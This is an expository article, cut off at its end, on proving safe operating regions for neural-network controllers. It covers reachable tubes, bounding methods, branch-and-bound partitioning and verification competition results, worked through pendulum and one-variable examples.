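# Certified safe operating regions of learned controllers

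## What a certified region tells you that a yes-or-no verdict does not

A certified region of a learned controller is a set of operating conditions (starting states, disturbances and physical parameters) over which someone has proved, for a stated model, that the controller keeps a system safe. The subject lies between control theory, which studies how to steer physical systems, and formal verification, which proves properties of programs and machines that testing can only check on samples. Most of these controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. They can steer well, but nobody can tell from their weights what they will do in a state they never encountered in training.

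The standard small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod on a motorised pivot that falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. Two numbers describe its state: the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) gives the equations of motion as

θ′ = ω

ω′ = (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²)

where g is gravity, ℓ the length of the rod, m its mass and u the torque of the motor. The gravity term pushes the rod further the way it already leans. The controller is a function that reads θ and ω and picks u; in this case it is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units, with the torque capped at 4mgℓ. Engineers call the pendulum the plant. Controller and plant running together form the closed loop, in which each torque changes the state that the controller reads next.

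A safety property specifies what must not happen. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019), the pendulum starts with its angle and velocity each between −0.35 and 0.35 and fails if either leaves the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The problem is to determine whether any starting state leads to failure within K time steps, where K is the horizon. The more general definition in *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds a set of admissible perturbations and a goal set that every trajectory must reach, and lets the unsafe set change from one step to the next.

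A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property for every point of a given set at once. Simulation cannot do this, because even the small square of starting states above contains infinitely many points. α,β-CROWN is one leading verifier for neural networks. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) describe it in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* as a program that takes a function, a box of inputs, a target set for the outputs and a time limit. It returns "true" if every input in the box maps into the target set, "false" if at least one does not, and "unknown" if it runs out of time or cannot decide.

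### One counterexample or half the space

A verifier returns "true" only if the controller is safe from every starting state in the box, so a single failing state is enough for a "false". A pendulum controller that fails only in the far corner of the box, where the rod starts out leaning hard and falling fast, gets the same verdict as one that drops the rod from half of all starting states. The user therefore learns little more from a "false" than from falsification, which searches for a concrete counterexample by simulation or optimization. Falsification takes less computation, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) classes it among the methods with weaker guarantees, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

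*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks with the same "unsafe" verdict can differ widely in how often they fail. It reports the violation rate, which is the fraction of the inputs covered by a property on which the network violates that property. Among several small networks with two inputs and one shared property, three that a verifier would call unsafe had rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. The paper also tests ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance that serves as a standard benchmark. One ACAS Xu property requires that when an intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which marks the least recommended advice. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate this property, so a verifier would call them unsafe too. For the five of these whose intervals appear in the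 main results, the violation rate is between 0.45% and 5.22%, at a confidence of at least 99%.

A rate still doesn't show where the failures lie. In *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani mapped the safe and unsafe starting states of a pendulum that can bounce off a wall, by growing regions backward from known outcomes. For some of their neural controllers, the map shows a thin unsafe strip, at angles between 0.05 and 0.10, in the middle of a large safe area. The strip is a small part of the space, but it matters much more than an equal unsafe area in a remote corner would, because a small nudge can push a pendulum into it from a safe starting state nearby.

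Failures can also be numerous and scattered, which a verdict of "unsafe" does not show. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried to prove that a neural network driving behind another car on a highway never hits it. The proof failed, and their tool listed more than 14,900 separate regions of counterexamples.

### Safe, unsafe and unknown

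Anyone who gets a "false" can shrink the box by hand and ask again. Methods that return a region do this systematically: they divide the space of operating conditions into pieces, called cells, and give each cell one of three labels. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, state the rule in terms of a margin ρ, a number that is zero or more when a trajectory satisfies the property and negative when it does not. For the pendulum, ρ could be the smallest distance that the angle keeps from its limit of 0.5 during the run. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on ρ that hold for every start in the cell:

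- if the lower bound is at least zero, the cell is proved safe;
- if the upper bound is below zero, the cell is proved unsafe;
- if zero lies between the bounds, the cell is unknown.

A cell with bounds of 0.08 and 0.20 is safe, then, and one with bounds of −0.10 and 0.20 stays open.

The bounds come from a reachable tube, a sequence of sets that contains every state the closed loop can be in at each time step. The tube is larger than it needs to be. It holds all real trajectories and also some that can never occur, because exact sets are too expensive to compute. Taking the worst margin over too many trajectories can only make the result more pessimistic. The error therefore falls on one side: the method may leave a safe cell among the unknown ones, but it never labels a cell safe when the cell contains an unsafe point. A method with this property is sound. Overestimating the behaviour of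 the system underestimates the set of safe conditions, and the true safe set sits between two sets that the method does know:

proved safe ⊆ truly safe ⊆ everything except proved unsafe

The unknown cells are the gap between the two.

The safe part has to err toward leaving states out because people act on it. Wrongly leaving out a state restricts the operator unnecessarily, but wrongly including one may lead the operator to start the pendulum there and crash it. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) likewise describes calling part of a safe area unsafe as acceptable, but not calling part of an unsafe area safe. For the same reason, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, exclude from their safe set every piece that is still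 undecided when their procedure reaches its finest resolution.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the empty set contains no unsafe points. A pendulum experiment in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) compared methods for recovering the starting states from which the rod stays within 0.6π of upright for 0.7 seconds, without access to the equations of motion. One baseline returned a set that extended beyond the true safe set. Another was so conservative about its model that it returned the empty set. The proposed method returned a set that lay entirely inside the true one. It makes sense to prefer a larger set only when comparing sets that contain no unsafe points.

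"Unknown" describes the state of the proof and need not reflect anything about the controller. Geng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unknown cell. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe points, so even the tightest bounds could not prove the whole cell safe or unsafe. In a loose cell, the points are all safe or all unsafe, but the computed bounds are too wide to show which. They changed how they split these cells, without changing the controller, and cut the unknown share of a cart-pole problem (balancing a pole on a moving cart) from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same computing budget.

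When a property requires the system to reach a goal, some starts can be neither safe nor unsafe. Sadraddini and colleagues call a start safe if the pendulum reaches a goal region and unsafe if it leaves the permitted states. With certain networks, the rod did neither from some starts. It hit the wall, bounced and hit it again, so those starts stayed unclassified. More computing of the same kind would not classify them, because neither label applies.

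### Four sets that go by similar names

Papers use "safe region" and similar terms for at least four different objects, and a proof about one often does not apply to another.

One kind of certified region is a set of starting states that are safe for a fixed horizon, such as K time steps or 0.7 seconds in the pendulum problems. A certificate for 0.7 seconds does not cover what happens afterward. The rod may still be upright at that moment but already impossible to keep from falling.

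An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. Song and colleagues explain why such sets are useful. If an invariant set I does not overlap with the set of forbidden states F, any trajectory that starts in I stays there and never reaches F. The check for invariance can be short because it covers only one time step. If the closed loop maps every state in I back into I, it does so at every later step too. Invariance alone does not guarantee safety, because an invariant set can overlap with F, as it does for the pendulum that bounces forever against the wall.

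The third object is a set of inputs on which a single output of the network is acceptable. The ACAS Xu rule above is an example, because it constrains the network's advice in one situation but does not cover how the aircraft then moves. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call such checks step-wise and warn that a controller can pass them at every step and still fail over a long run, as small errors add up. They describe finding where in its state space a controller fails as an emerging line of research, and in its general form this is an enumeration problem that is computationally very hard. Their comparison table marks five methods as able to return regions. Four of these are step-wise and so produce this third object, and a reader who takes their output for a map of safe starting states will overestimate what it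 certifies.

A step-wise check can still guarantee safety without a time limit if it tests the right condition. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car on a line that must keep its position p above zero. The controller chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. Suppose that for every p > 0 the network picks a v with p + Tv > 0. Until the next decision, the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv, and both are positive, so it stays above zero. The next decision then starts from a positive position, so the same argument applies indefinitely. The network check covers only one output at a time, so the unlimited guarantee depends on a separate proof about the car's motion, which supplies both the invariant (p > 0) and the condition on v. If the real car moves differently from the model, the guarantee lapses even though the network has passed the check.

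The last object is in a different space from the others. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define the tolerance of a controller as the largest set Δ of parameter deviations such that, for every δ in Δ, the system altered by δ still satisfies the property. A deviation might be a heavier rod or a weaker motor. In one of their examples, a simulated car has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, and the deviations are multipliers on its steering and speed commands. Under the trained controller, the car complies at the nominal values but swerves across a boundary at some others.

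Zhang and colleagues consider the full set Δ intractable to compute, so they search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation. If the search finds a violation at distance d from the nominal parameters, no ball around them with a radius larger than d can lie inside Δ. The search may miss closer violations, so it can show that a claimed region is too large but cannot certify that a region is safe.

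### Why people want the region

The simplest use of a certified region is to compare controllers. When two controllers both fail somewhere, Marzari and colleagues propose ranking them by violation rate. This rate equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely. In a closed loop they are not, because the controller steers the system towards some states and away from others. A controller with a larger unsafe area may therefore be the better choice if it hardly ever enters that area. A map of the unsafe areas at least makes it possible to consider how often each controller enters them.

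A map of exactly where each proof holds also makes it possible to use several imperfect controllers in place of one good one. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) collects the starting regions that it could not verify as safe, groups them into clusters and fine-tunes a separate copy of the controller for each cluster. At run time, the starting state determines which copy is used. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) chains controllers instead. The first brings the system to the goal from a limited set of starting states, while avoiding a forbidden zone drawn larger than the real one. Each later controller handles more starting states, a forbidden zone closer to the real one, or both, and only needs to reach the area where the previous controller already has a proof.

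The clustering procedure is also an example of retraining a controller where it fails. A region of failures gives the trainer many points to correct, rather than the one point that a single counterexample provides. For deviations in parameters, Zhang and colleagues argue that the violations nearest to the nominal system deserve attention first, because they are the most likely to occur in practice.

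The remaining motive is to limit deployment. Song and colleagues consider an authority that receives a finished controller from a vendor and cannot change it. If the verdict over the whole state space is "unsafe", the authority can only refuse the controller. With a certified region, it can approve the controller on condition that the system starts inside that region, and the developer can narrow the operational design domain (the declared conditions of use) to match. This works only for conditions that somebody can check. For example, a sensor can measure a pendulum's angle before the motor starts, but the friction in its pivot may be unknown.

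## Proving safety for a single box of operating conditions

Most searches for a certified region call the same subroutine many times. It takes one box of operating conditions, computes a reachable tube and checks the tube against the property. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the loop that many tools still follow:

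1. Bound every output that the network can give on the current set of states.
2. Apply the equations of the plant to those states and outputs, which gives a set that contains every possible next state.
3. Take that set as the new current set and repeat until the horizon.
4. Check whether any set in the sequence overlaps the unsafe states.

If none of the sets computed from the box overlaps the unsafe states, every start in the box is safe. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove this by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first set is the box itself, so it contains every start. If the set at step k contains every state the closed loop can be in at step k, then the set at step k + 1 contains every state it can be in at step k + 1, because each step can only overestimate the reachable states. If any set overlaps the unsafe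 states, the box's safety remains unknown.

### A system small enough to check by hand

Take a plant with a single state variable x, where x′ now stands for the state one time step later:

x′ = 1.5x + u

Without control, x grows by half at every step. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

The controller outputs u = −x when x is between −1 and 1. Outside that range it saturates, at −1 when x is above 1 and at 1 when x is below −1. The property to prove is that |x| stays at or below 3 from step 0 to step 5.

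For x between −1 and 1, the closed loop is x′ = 0.5x, so the state shrinks towards zero. Above 1 it is x′ = 1.5x − 1, which has a fixed point at x = 2 and multiplies any distance from 2 by 1.5 at each step. States that start between 1 and 2 therefore decrease towards zero, and states that start above 2 grow without bound, but a state that starts no higher than 2 + 1/1.5⁵, about 2.13, is still within 3 at step 5. By symmetry, the exact safe set runs from about −2.13 to 2.13, and the box [0, 1] is well inside it.

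### Interval bounds

The way to bound a network that takes the least computation is to keep only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. On [0, 1] the controller's output ranges over exactly [−1, 0], and 1.5x ranges over [0, 1.5]. Adding the two intervals gives [−1, 1.5] for the next state, although the true range is [0, 0.5]. To reach −1, x would have to be 0 in the plant and 1 in the controller at once. The second step starts from [−1, 1.5], where u covers [−1, 1], and gives [−2.5, 3.25]. The upper end is above 3, so the box is still unknown after two steps, even though the system is heading for zero.

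Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, call this the dependency problem and illustrate it with s − s, where s is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The difference is 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. An accurate network verifier joined to an accurate plant solver can therefore still produce a poor tube. The range of u above and the plant equation were both exact, and the whole error came from passing only that range to the plant equation.

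Using interval arithmetic inside the network loosens the bounds further, because it also ignores the dependence between neurons. On [−1, 1.5], the first ReLU ranges over [0, 2.5] and the second over [0, 0.5]. Treating them as independent gives a range of [−1.5, 1.5] for u, although the controller's output always stays within [−1, 1].

### Keeping the linear relation

On [0, 1], x + 1 ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≤ 0, so the first ReLU passes its input through and the second outputs 0. Therefore u = −x exactly across the box. A method that substitutes this relation into the plant equation gets x′ = 0.5x. The tube is then [0, 0.5], [0, 0.25] and so on down to [0, 0.03], and a single call certifies the box.

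When a neuron's input changes sign within the box, no single line describes the neuron, and the CROWN family of methods encloses it between two lines instead. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the bounds for an input z between l < 0 and h > 0:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the verifier may choose. The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. At each neuron it substitutes the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only a linear function of the original input remains. A linear function over a box takes its worst value at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. One backward pass takes about as much computation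 as a gradient. The pass needs l and h for every neuron, and the tightest values come from running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron.

The wider box [0, 2] shows the relaxation at work. Only the second neuron changes sign there, with x − 1 running from −1 to 1. Its upper line is x/2 and its lower line is α(x − 1), so the next state satisfies

0.5x + α(x − 1) ≤ x′ ≤ x

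With slope α = 0, the bounds are 0 and 2, which is the true range. The box maps into itself, so the method certifies it for any number of steps. With α = 1, the lower bound drops to −1. The choice of slope can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to tuning these slopes by gradient ascent. Interval bounds on the same box reach 5.5 at the second step.

The relaxation does not capture the bend in the neuron, so at x = 1 the upper line allows a next state as large as 1, although the true value is 0.5. This slack does not affect the result here because the largest next state occurs at the end of the box, where the line touches the curve. In a network with many neurons that change sign, the slack from one layer passes into the next.

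A verifier also has to decide what to carry from one time step to the next. If it shrinks each result to a box, it loses any relation between state variables. After a few steps, a pendulum's possible angles and velocities may lie along a thin slanted strip, and the smallest upright box around that strip includes corners that no trajectory visits. Trapiello's group avoids this with symbolic zonotopes, which write every quantity as a centre plus multiples of named unknowns between −1 and 1. The box [0, 1] becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5s. The controller then gives u = −0.5 − 0.5s, with the same s, and the next state is

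1.5(0.5 + 0.5s) − 0.5 − 0.5s = 0.25 + 0.25s

which is the correct [0, 0.5]. Had u received a fresh unknown t in place of s, the result would have been 0.25 + 0.75s − 0.5t, or [−1, 1.5], the interval answer again. Each relaxed neuron adds an unknown of its own to account for its error, so the expressions grow. To keep them manageable, the method merges the least important unknowns into new independent ones, which loses some of the dependencies again.

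### Star sets and branch-and-bound

Star sets can avoid the relaxation error. A star set consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear inequalities on the weights. A linear layer maps a star set to another star set without approximation. A ReLU whose input takes both signs over the set splits it into two star sets, one for negative inputs and one for positive inputs. On [0, 2], the split at x = 1 gives two exact pieces, with x′ = 0.5x on the left and x′ = 1.5x − 1 on the right.

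In the worst case, the number of pieces in an exact analysis doubles with every neuron that changes sign. The star-set tool NNV therefore leaves exact analysis until last. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then uses a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and runs exact analysis only if the other steps have failed and the problem permits it. If the property is false, exact analysis can also return the complete set of inputs that violate it, whereas most verifiers return a single counterexample.

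In branch-and-bound, the verifier first computes quick bounds for the whole box. If they are inconclusive, it cuts the box in two and bounds each half, where fewer neurons have inputs that change sign and the lines fit more closely. It can also split on a neuron, treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including these case assumptions in the bounds. The crude method from the interval example certifies none of the boxes when [0, 1] is cut into eight equal parts, but certifies all of them when it is cut into sixteen.

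With several input variables, it matters which one the verifier cuts. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The simpler rule cuts the longest side of the box. The other uses the linear lower bound the verifier has just computed and cuts the side with the largest |aᵢ|(hᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is the coefficient of variable i and hᵢ − lᵢ is the side's length. This avoids cutting a long side along which the function hardly changes. The bounds for different pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can compute tens of thousands of them at once.

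α,β-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample first, then computes bounds once over the whole box, and then runs branch-and-bound. If time runs out before every piece is proved safe, the whole box counts as unknown, whereas methods that return a region keep the pieces already proved.

Ladner and colleagues report results that show how much the cutting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier entered in the competition, searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN bounds but never branches. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, these bounds alone were enough to prove 54 of the 139 properties that the leading tools proved. On cersyve, a set of safety conditions for control systems that must hold across a whole bounded state space, SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the six true properties.

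### Why bounds grow with width and horizon

In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) explains that relaxations get looser as the input set grows, and that this looseness compounds in a closed loop because overestimating the output enlarges the next input set.

In the example system, while x stays between −1 and 1, the crude method adds an interval 1.5 times as wide as the box to one as wide as the box. The computed width therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 per step, but the true width halves. For a box centred on zero, this growth limits the half-width the method can certify to 0.21 over three steps and 0.034 over five. Each further step divides the limit by 2.5, even though every starting value up to 2 is safe forever.

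Whether the crude method certifies a box depends on more than the box's width. It certifies [1.75, 2], which is close to the edge of the safe set. The controller's output u is constant at −1 there, so ignoring how u depends on x loses nothing. The upper bound is correct at 2 for the first four steps, then rises to 2.27 at the fifth, after the lower end has dropped below 1, but this is still under 3. The box [0.75, 1] is equally wide and further from danger, but u varies across it, and the upper bound reaches 4.09 at step 4. The method can therefore fail to certify cells in the middle of a safe region while certifying cells near its edge.

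With smooth functions, width can be an absolute barrier. Many closed-loop tools replace such functions with Taylor polynomials, which approximate a function around the centre of the current set. Xie and Alanwar prove that for some common functions no increase in the degree of the polynomial helps beyond a certain width. Their main case is a sigmoid gate, a smooth switch that blends two control modes around a switching point. The half-width that a Taylor method can certify for this gate is always less than

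d = √(m² + π²τ²)

where m is the distance from the centre of the set to the switching point, and τ is smaller the more abruptly the gate switches. With τ = 0.1 and a set centred on the switching point, the limit is 0.31. It is tightest where the controller changes its decision, which is often where a proof matters most. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval instead of its centre, have no such limit, and the width they can certify grows in proportion to their degree. Replacing one with the other turned some closed-loop results from unknown into proven, with the rest of the method unchanged.

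### What current verifiers handle

Two annual competitions measure the state of the art. In the one for closed-loop systems, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) ran four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 problems. The controllers had at most 5 hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The table lists some of the problems, with the horizon in control steps.

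| Problem | State variables | Horizon | Result for the given starting box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | three tools proved it, in 0.6 to 4 seconds |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 seconds, CORA in 412 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
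| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no tool proved it |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | no tool proved it for the full box |

The number of state variables poorly predicts how hard a problem is to verify. The quadrotor has twelve, and although six start at exactly zero, CROWN-Reach still had to divide the starting box into 1,024 pieces. Cart-pole has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so overestimates can compound over 500 steps. In the docking problem, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear property. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable, but the tube it computed grew uncontrollably.

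Several verification attempts failed on the original box but succeeded on a smaller one. CORA proved the cart-pole property after the starting box was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the volume. JuliaReach could handle the quadrotor only with each of the six varying dimensions cut to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. The original boxes can also be small. In one attitude-control problem, each of the six state variables starts within an interval 0.01 wide, so a proof covers very little of the conditions in which a controller has to work.

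The two navigation rows compare networks of the same size on the same task. The robust network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA's proof took 2.3 seconds for it, compared with 412 seconds for the other network. How much a verifier can certify therefore depends partly on how the controller was trained. The tools changed less over the past year. On the same problems and hardware as in 2025, they solved essentially the same cases, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several.

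Verifiers can handle far larger networks outside a control loop. VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, tests networks in isolation, and its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the competition's largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those properties concern small changes to one image and a single pass through the network. The competition's control problems are much smaller. The cersyve networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 cases. These cases cover a whole state space but check a condition on only one time step, so no error builds up over a horizon.

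A program that implements a sound verification method can still be unsound, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones, and because the code may have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Vibecheck had none and finished second. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

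Whether a property holds can also depend on how the control loop is modeled. Three of the closed-loop tools proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that sets a torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next update. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting state from which the same network violates the property.

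## Dividing the space into safe, unsafe and unknown cells

Several closed-loop tools failed on a starting box but succeeded on a smaller one that somebody had chosen by hand. A partition algorithm makes the cuts itself and keeps every piece that it settles:

```
waiting = [initial box]
safe, unsafe, unknown = empty lists

while waiting is not empty:
    if time has run out:
        move every waiting cell to unknown
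        leave the loop
    take a cell c out of waiting
    verdict = verify(c)
    if verdict is "safe":          add c to safe
    else if verdict is "unsafe":   add c to unsafe
    else if width(c) <= minimum:   add c to unknown
    else:                          split c, add the pieces to waiting

return safe, unsafe, unknown
```

A cell is unsafe if every point in it violates the property. A verifier returns "false" after finding just one violating point, so that result should count as "unknown" and lead to a split. Otherwise, the map will show safe starting states as unsafe. Tools differ on this. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) analyses VERAPAK, a verifier that labels a cell unsafe whether every point violates the property or only one is known to. VERAPAK cuts a cell that holds a known counterexample so that the counterexample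 ends up in a smaller piece.

### Origin in parameter estimation

The algorithm is older than the verification of neural networks. An engineer fitting a model to measurements with known error bounds may want all the parameter values consistent with the data, not just the best fit. *Set Inversion via Interval-Analysis for Nonlinear Bounded-Error Estimation* (Jaulin and Walter, 1993) treats this as set inversion, which means finding all inputs that a function f maps into a set Y of acceptable outputs. Their companion article from the same year, *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, lists the steps. The method needs an inclusion function F, which takes a box and returns a box containing every output of f on it. If F(box) lies inside Y, the input box is feasible, and if F(box) and Y do not overlap, it is unfeasible. The algorithm bisects any other box unless its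 width is within a tolerance ε.

This method gives a certified region if f is the safety margin ρ of a starting state and Y is the set of nonnegative numbers. The bounds on ρ from the reachable tube then serve as the inclusion function. Jaulin and Walter showed how to use the method in control, to find all the parameters, including those of a controller, for which a linear system is stable.

They preferred boxes to random samples or a grid of test points, which can miss a small subset of the space. In an extreme case from *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), a cart-pole controller scored close to the maximum in ordinary tests, and only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to a failure within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

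### Why the result is sound whenever it stops

Each cell in the safe list has its own proof, independent of the verdicts on other cells, so a user can stop the algorithm at any time and still rely on the list. Cells still waiting then count as unknown, so the certified region is smaller than after a full run but no less reliable.

The unsafe and unknown cells account for the rest of the box only if the pieces of each split cell together cover the whole cell. If a bug drops a piece, the safe list is still correct, but a user who sees no unsafe or unknown cells will wrongly conclude that the entire box is safe. Davis and colleagues therefore modelled VERAPAK's splitting step in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the splitting is correct and that the main loop terminates. Their model lets the verifier return any verdict, even "unknown" every time, so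 the proof covers any verifier that is sound and whose counterexamples are real. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds, which can leave a small gap between one slice and the next. They test the Python code separately, on generated inputs.

The loop needs a minimum cell width or a time limit to end, because at least one piece of a mixed cell normally still straddles the border between safe and unsafe starting states, however the algorithm cuts it.

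### The clipped controller from 0 to 3

The one-variable system from the previous section illustrates the algorithm. Its closed loop is x′ = 0.5x up to x = 1 and x′ = 1.5x − 1 above that, and the state must stay at or below 3 for five steps. Because the next state increases with x, the runs from the two ends of a cell give exact bounds on all runs that start between them. A cell is therefore safe if the run from its upper end stays at or below 3, and unsafe if the run from its lower end exceeds 3. The true border between safe and unsafe starting states is at about 2.132.

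| Level | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 3] unknown (whole range) | |
| 1 | [0, 1.5] safe | [1.5, 3] unknown |
| 2 | [1.5, 2.25] unknown | [2.25, 3] unsafe |
| 3 | [1.5, 1.875] safe | [1.875, 2.25] unknown |
| 4 | [1.875, 2.0625] safe | [2.0625, 2.25] unknown |
| 5 | [2.0625, 2.15625] unknown | [2.15625, 2.25] unsafe |

After 11 calls to the verifier, the algorithm has certified [0, 2.0625] safe and proved [2.15625, 3] unsafe, and 1/32 of the range is still unknown. A uniform grid of 32 cells would need 32 calls to produce the same map. Each further level takes two calls and halves the unknown part, which never reaches zero.

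The order in which the algorithm takes cells from the waiting list does not affect soundness, but it does affect how much has been certified if the algorithm stops early. If it takes the oldest cell first, it has certified [0, 1.5] after five calls. If it takes the newest first and starts with upper halves, it has certified nothing after five calls, because it has been working toward the border while [0, 1.5] is still on the waiting list. Geng and colleagues use simulations that take little compute to decide which cells to verify first.

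Exact bounds are available in this example, but usually they are not. With the crude interval bounds, which ignore how the controller's output depends on x, the same five levels take 43 calls and leave 12 of the 32 smallest cells unknown. One of these is a mixed cell, which contains the border. The other 11 are loose cells that cover the range from 0 to 1.03, in the middle of the safe region. A sixth level of cuts certifies all 11 and shrinks the mixed cell by half. This brings the total to 67 calls, compared with 13 using exact bounds.

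Splitting therefore removes loose cells completely but only makes mixed cells smaller. This holds in general if the bounds tighten as the cells shrink. Jaulin and Walter proved that, under that condition and a few technical ones, the inner and outer unions of boxes both converge to the true set. A verifier can also settle a loose cell without splitting the starting states. CLIPPER, the algorithm in *Closing the Loop*, can split the states at a later time step or treat the two cases of a neuron separately, but neither refinement helps with a mixed cell.

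### What each extra dimension costs

In one dimension, the border between safe and unsafe starts is a point, and only one cell contains it. In two dimensions the border is a curve, and in d dimensions it is a surface of dimension d − 1. With 32 divisions per axis, a smooth border crosses roughly one cell in each column of the grid, or about 32^(d−1) cells in total. A slanted border crosses more cells. In a 32 × 32 grid, a diagonal curve can pass through as many as 63.

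The unknown share of the volume does not grow with the dimension. It is about 32^(d−1)/32^d, or 1/32, whatever d is. The amount of work does grow. If the bounds are exact and the algorithm halves each unknown cell along every axis, one unknown cell produces 2^d new calls, and the total over five levels is

1 + 2^d (1 + 2^(d−1) + 4^(d−1) + 8^(d−1) + 16^(d−1))

| Dimensions | Cells in the full grid | Cells on the border | Verifier calls | Time at one second per call |
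|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 11 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 1,024 | 32 | 125 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 | 74,897 | 21 hours |
| 6 | 1,073,741,824 | 33,554,432 | 69,273,665 | 2.2 years |

These figures are optimistic because loose cells add to them. Halving the unknown share again multiplies the number of border cells by 2 in two dimensions and by 32 in six. Jaulin and Walter called this exponential growth the main limitation of their method and considered fewer than ten parameters realistic. The general problem is also hard in the complexity-theoretic sense.

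Each operating condition that the map distinguishes adds a dimension, so the map for a pendulum with unknown mass and friction has four dimensions instead of two. Keeping a condition as a range inside every cell avoids the extra dimension, but each proof must then hold for the worst value in the range.

Starting with one large box and cutting it only where necessary reduces the number of cells and avoids unnecessary verification calls in areas that a single large cell can certify. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) applies this approach while training a controller for a robot that moves among obstacles. After each round of training, the method cuts or merges cells according to how far each cell's reachable set overlaps the unsafe states. Cells far from obstacles stay large, and the method needs noticeably fewer cells than uniform cutting for equally tight bounds.

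### Linking cells to get a guarantee without a horizon

A reachable tube covers a fixed number of steps. The same kind of partition can also give a guarantee with no time limit, if the verifier computes only one step from each cell and records where it leads:

1. Divide the whole state space into cells, including states in which the system never starts.
2. For each cell, bound the controller's possible outputs with a network verifier and apply one step of the plant equations.
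3. Link the cell to every cell that the result overlaps.
4. Flag all unsafe cells, and treat everything outside the grid as flagged.
5. Flag every cell that has a link to a flagged one, and repeat until nothing changes.

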